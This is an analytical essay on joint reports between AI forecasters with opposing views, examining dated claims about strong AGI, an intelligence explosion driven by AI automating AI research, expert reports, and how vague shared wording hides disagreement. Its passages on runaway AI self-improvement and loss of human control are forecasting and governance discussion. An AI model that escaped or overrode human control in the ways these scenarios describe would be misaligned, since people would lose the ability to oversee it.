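| What if AI automates AI research? | Rapid gains in ability | Other limits, such as a lack of real-world data, could hold it back |

Two parts that a joint report needs are missing: the five set no date for review, and neither side says what it would have to observe in the next few years to change its mind. A reader asked them in the comments what would change their minds. As a test case, the reader asked whether AI would still count as normal technology if it did 60 to 70 per cent of AI research by 2027 but people still supplied the creative ideas. The five do say that they are working on measurements to tell the two futures apart.

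### Why they didn't meet in the middle

Many people have looked for a position halfway between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor think one is surprisingly hard to find, because each is a coherent view of how technology affects society, and a mixture may contradict itself. For the same reason, they expect that if they are wrong, they will be "wrong wholesale."

Suppose, for example, that one person expects strong AGI in 2030 and another in 2080. The midpoint is 2055, but the first person expects everything to have changed long before then, and the second expects nothing special for another 25 years. Somebody who can't choose between the two should prepare for both dates rather than for 2055.

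But Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty. In the same guide, they say that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one set without the other. Somebody could therefore take a middle position, believing that businesses will adopt AI slowly and also that nobody can control a very capable system without aligning it.

The joint text avoids the problem by recording predictions that both views happen to make about the next few years, instead of averaging the two views. One such prediction is that early 2029 will probably still look basically like 2025. The views agree less about later dates. When the *AI 2027* side asks what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a scenario, because they think such forecasts are meaningful only if you already hold the *AI 2027* view.

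### What happened to the dated claims

The five had agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, although the *AI 2027* side agreed "only barely". A year later, at least one of them would probably not sign the same text. On 27 November 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarised a conversation between Kokotajlo and the AI researcher Ege Erdil. Kokotajlo now thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and he expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil puts the chance of the explosion at about 20 per cent.

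Kokotajlo's colleagues seem to have moved as well. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the group has gone slightly too far. He puts the chance of a system that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at a bit less than even. He also warns that people use "timelines" to mean the arrival of different things. A system could automate AI research without being able to do everything else that strong AGI requires, so these forecasts don't all contradict the joint text.

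Kokotajlo's median forecast for strong AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* came out. He had moved it to 2030 by November 2025, and he later moved his forecasts earlier again. An estimate that changes this much in under two years needs a review date. His revisions don't show that the agreed claim was wrong. Nobody can establish that before 2029 unless strong AGI arrives first.

The other dated claims vary in how easily anybody could judge them:

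| Claim | Can anyone judge it yet? |
|---|---|
| It is possible that AI will match or beat experts on all the named benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | No, and a failure wouldn't refute it, because the five said only that it was possible |
| AIs won't be able to discover new science independently by early 2029 | Perhaps, depending on what counts as science |
| In early 2029 the world will look basically as it did in 2025 | No, and the five didn't say how much change would be too much |
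| None of the five would be very surprised if AI couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029 | No, because the claim is about surprise |

The benchmark claim gets weaker as it becomes more precise. A stricter editor would have asked for a probability, because the heading says that most benchmarks "will likely" saturate soon, while the version with dates says only that this is possible.

The claim about science is the most likely to be proved wrong, because a prediction that AI won't be able to do something can fail early. In October 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189* that OpenAI had released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, with an average of three hours of computing per question. If the solutions are correct, they are certainly discoveries. But some people don't count mathematics as science, and a system that solves a problem somebody else posed may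 not be working "independently". The five defined neither "science" nor "independently", so both sides could still claim to have been right.

Narayanan's position may have shifted too. In September 2025 he and Kapoor wrote that their framework applied even if AI began to improve itself, though they acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In the text of a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives self-improving AI as one possible cause. He still thinks no milestone in a lab will suddenly put everybody out of work. If the five revised their joint text now, they could turn the exception for a discontinuity into an entry on what would change his mind.

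### A report with more than ninety authors

Writing a report that five people accept is much easier than writing one for an entire field. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, has more than 90 named authors, including Narayanan, Kapoor and Geoffrey Hinton. Governments asked for the series at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Researchers write the text, then senior advisers and a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comment on it. The chair and the writers have the final say. By contrast, governments approve the UN climate panel's summary for policymakers line by line.

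This process lets the writers record a disagreement without getting every government's consent to the wording. The report aims to summarise the evidence and doesn't recommend particular policies, which also removes one source of conflict. But so many people are named on it that a reader can't assume each of them would defend every sentence.

Its forecast of progress to 2030 shows how to word a claim for so many people. According to the report, progress could plausibly slow or plateau, perhaps because data or energy runs short. It could also continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems start to speed up AI research. Both Narayanan and Kokotajlo could accept that forecast.

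They could both accept it because it covers nearly everything that might happen. Suppose one expert gives the three outcomes probabilities of 50, 45 and 5 per cent, and another gives them 5, 25 and 70. If both think a 5 per cent chance is enough to call something plausible, they can sign the same sentence, although the second thinks dramatic acceleration is 14 times as likely as the first does. A minister who reads the sentence won't know how much to spend on preparing for dramatic acceleration.

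The range still has some use. Anybody who thinks acceleration is impossible would refuse to sign, so a government can't cite the report as a reason to ignore that possibility. The causes also give readers something to watch, such as whether companies are running out of data. The writers could keep the sentence and add a chart of the contributors' own probabilities, without names if necessary. Readers would see whether the experts were spread evenly or in two camps, and nobody would have to change their view to sign.

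### Twenty-two authors on an intelligence explosion

A narrower group can make more definite claims. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including Bengio, Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), the company researchers signed in a personal capacity, so their signatures don't bind their employers.

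They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration, driven by AI, that compresses years of progress into months or less. They then review what might prevent it and grade the evidence on each point. One obstacle is that research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Whether AI can overcome this depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI has taken over all AI research, progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is exactly 1, and speeds up if *r* is above 1, because each round of improvements then expands the AI workforce by more than enough to offset the growing difficulty.

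Chan and colleagues cite estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They stress that these estimates are very uncertain. They also concede that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone isn't possible if research experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, which is unknown.

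This is close to the entry that the five opponents left out, since it names a measurement that ought to change people's minds. Chan and colleagues also ask governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, which would help settle the value of *r*. Narayanan and Kapoor might not treat that as decisive, because they think the main limits are outside the lab. But they and the *AI 2027* side have already agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, so both have a reason to support the reporting.

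Chan and colleagues' paper is a much weaker record of disagreement than the joint text, though. They write that the evidence is "mixed" but don't say which of them finds which part convincing, and they give no probability that an explosion will happen. The most prominent sceptics, Narayanan, Kapoor and Yann LeCun, are not among the authors, so the paper shows how much a group of worried people can agree on.

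Shortening a text also weakens its hedges. The Centre for the Governance of AI published a summary of *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* under the same title. The paper suggests that policymakers "consider" limits on how fast AI abilities can increase, and warns that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except a favourite. The summary lists a speed limit among the examples of what policymakers should "urgently prioritize", and omits the warning. Most people will read only the summary, so the signers of a joint report should agree on its summary too.

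*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a March paper for the research organisation RAND, proposes two things that humanity needs in order to benefit from AI, whatever else people believe. One is an "ecosystem" in which people live alongside AI and keep "meaningful agency". The other is a global security arrangement stable enough for people to build that ecosystem. Yuan (2026), in a Fudan University summary of the same title, highlights the RAND paper's claim that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding futures that take away their capacity for self-determination.

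That's a sensible place to begin a negotiation, since neither country wants to lose control of its own affairs. But one team wrote the proposal on behalf of everybody, so it isn't evidence that the two sides accept it. It also relies on "meaningful agency", which people could interpret very differently. If a president approves every recommendation an AI system makes because the advice has always been good, some would say that people are still in charge and others that they gave up control years ago. RAND's *Framing the Challenge* describes an aim of finding common ground that "moves beyond definitional disagreements", but the five opponents got further by defining their main term first.

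### When everybody agrees on a vague sentence

Joint reports fail most often when the signers agree on wording they would apply differently. A good check is to have each signer privately apply a sentence to the same case before anybody signs. For example, the five opponents agreed that today's AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems, including technology companies. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26 per cent of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. The five might give different answers if asked separately whether that breaks the rule.

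They also agreed that AI would spread through the economy in a "fairly gradual" way before strong AGI. The two sides had earlier disagreed about how fast it was already spreading. The AI Futures Project cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes, and only about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. "Fairly gradual" doesn't settle which of these figures matters. The five could have agreed on a measure, such as the share of working hours spent using AI, and recorded each side's forecast for 2028.

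The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, a 1995 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, that judges often agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on the theory behind the decision. One judge may care most about liberty and another about welfare, and both may still conclude that the state can't ban a particular newspaper. Sunstein thought this was usually good, because a court would never finish its work if the judges had to settle their philosophical differences first, and because the losing side can accept such a ruling without giving up its deepest beliefs.

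He also described the reverse kind of agreement, in which people accept a general principle, such as racial equality, but disagree about what it requires in a particular case. This allows people to adopt a constitution even if they could never have agreed on every case, and to leave the details to the courts.

Both kinds appear in the joint text. Its support for independent audits is mostly of the first kind. Kokotajlo wants companies to be open because he fears an intelligence explosion that outsiders don't notice, while Narayanan and Kapoor think openness is useful even if no explosion ever comes. They can support the same law for different reasons. "Transparent about the safety measures" is closer to the second kind, because the signers could disagree about what a company has to publish. A legislature can accept such wording if a regulator will decide the details later. A joint report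 is meant to save other people the argument, but wording like this only postpones it, because no court will rule on what the signers meant.

So the signers can leave their theories unsettled, as long as they are specific about the action or prediction they agree on. They should still write down their separate reasons, because they may stop agreeing on the action if the facts change, and a reader who saw only the shared rule couldn't predict that. For example, if researchers proved that an AI system was aligned, Kokotajlo might let it make important decisions, while somebody who objected to unelected power would still refuse.

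### A specimen

The example below applies this to Ngo and Dai's 2020 dispute over metaphilosophy. It is a reconstruction that neither man has signed. The agreed claims stay close to what one of them wrote and the other didn't dispute. The entry on what would change Dai's mind is a guess, and so is the second half of Ngo's entry.

> **Joint report on metaphilosophy and AI risk (reconstruction, unsigned)**
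>
> *Definitions.* A checkable question is one where people can tell a good answer from a bad one, such as which chess move wins. An open question is one where nobody yet knows how to tell, such as what would make the far future worth having. We don't use the word "metaphilosophy" below.
>
> *Agreed.* Dai's short posts don't set out every step of his argument. He worries more about humanity surviving with damaged values than about extinction. An argument can be worth discussing before anybody has shown it is right.
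>
> *Disputed.* We disagree about whether open questions are a separate problem for AI safety. Dai thinks they are, because AI systems may become very capable while still answering them badly, and people may act on the answers. Ngo has no firm view, because most of what Dai has written about philosophy seems to him to apply to thinking in general.
>
> We also disagree about who has to supply the evidence. Dai thinks anything smarter than people is dangerous until we know exactly what we are doing. Ngo thinks that whoever proposes a way for the world to go wrong has to support it in detail.
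>
> *What would change our minds.* Ngo would take the problem more seriously if Dai described it clearly enough to exclude chess and gave one example of a bad answer that led to permanent harm. Dai would worry less if AI systems found flaws in new philosophical arguments as reliably as they found mistakes in mathematics, and did so before experts had published those flaws.
>
> *Review.* We will review this report on 1 June 2021, or as soon as Dai publishes a longer account.
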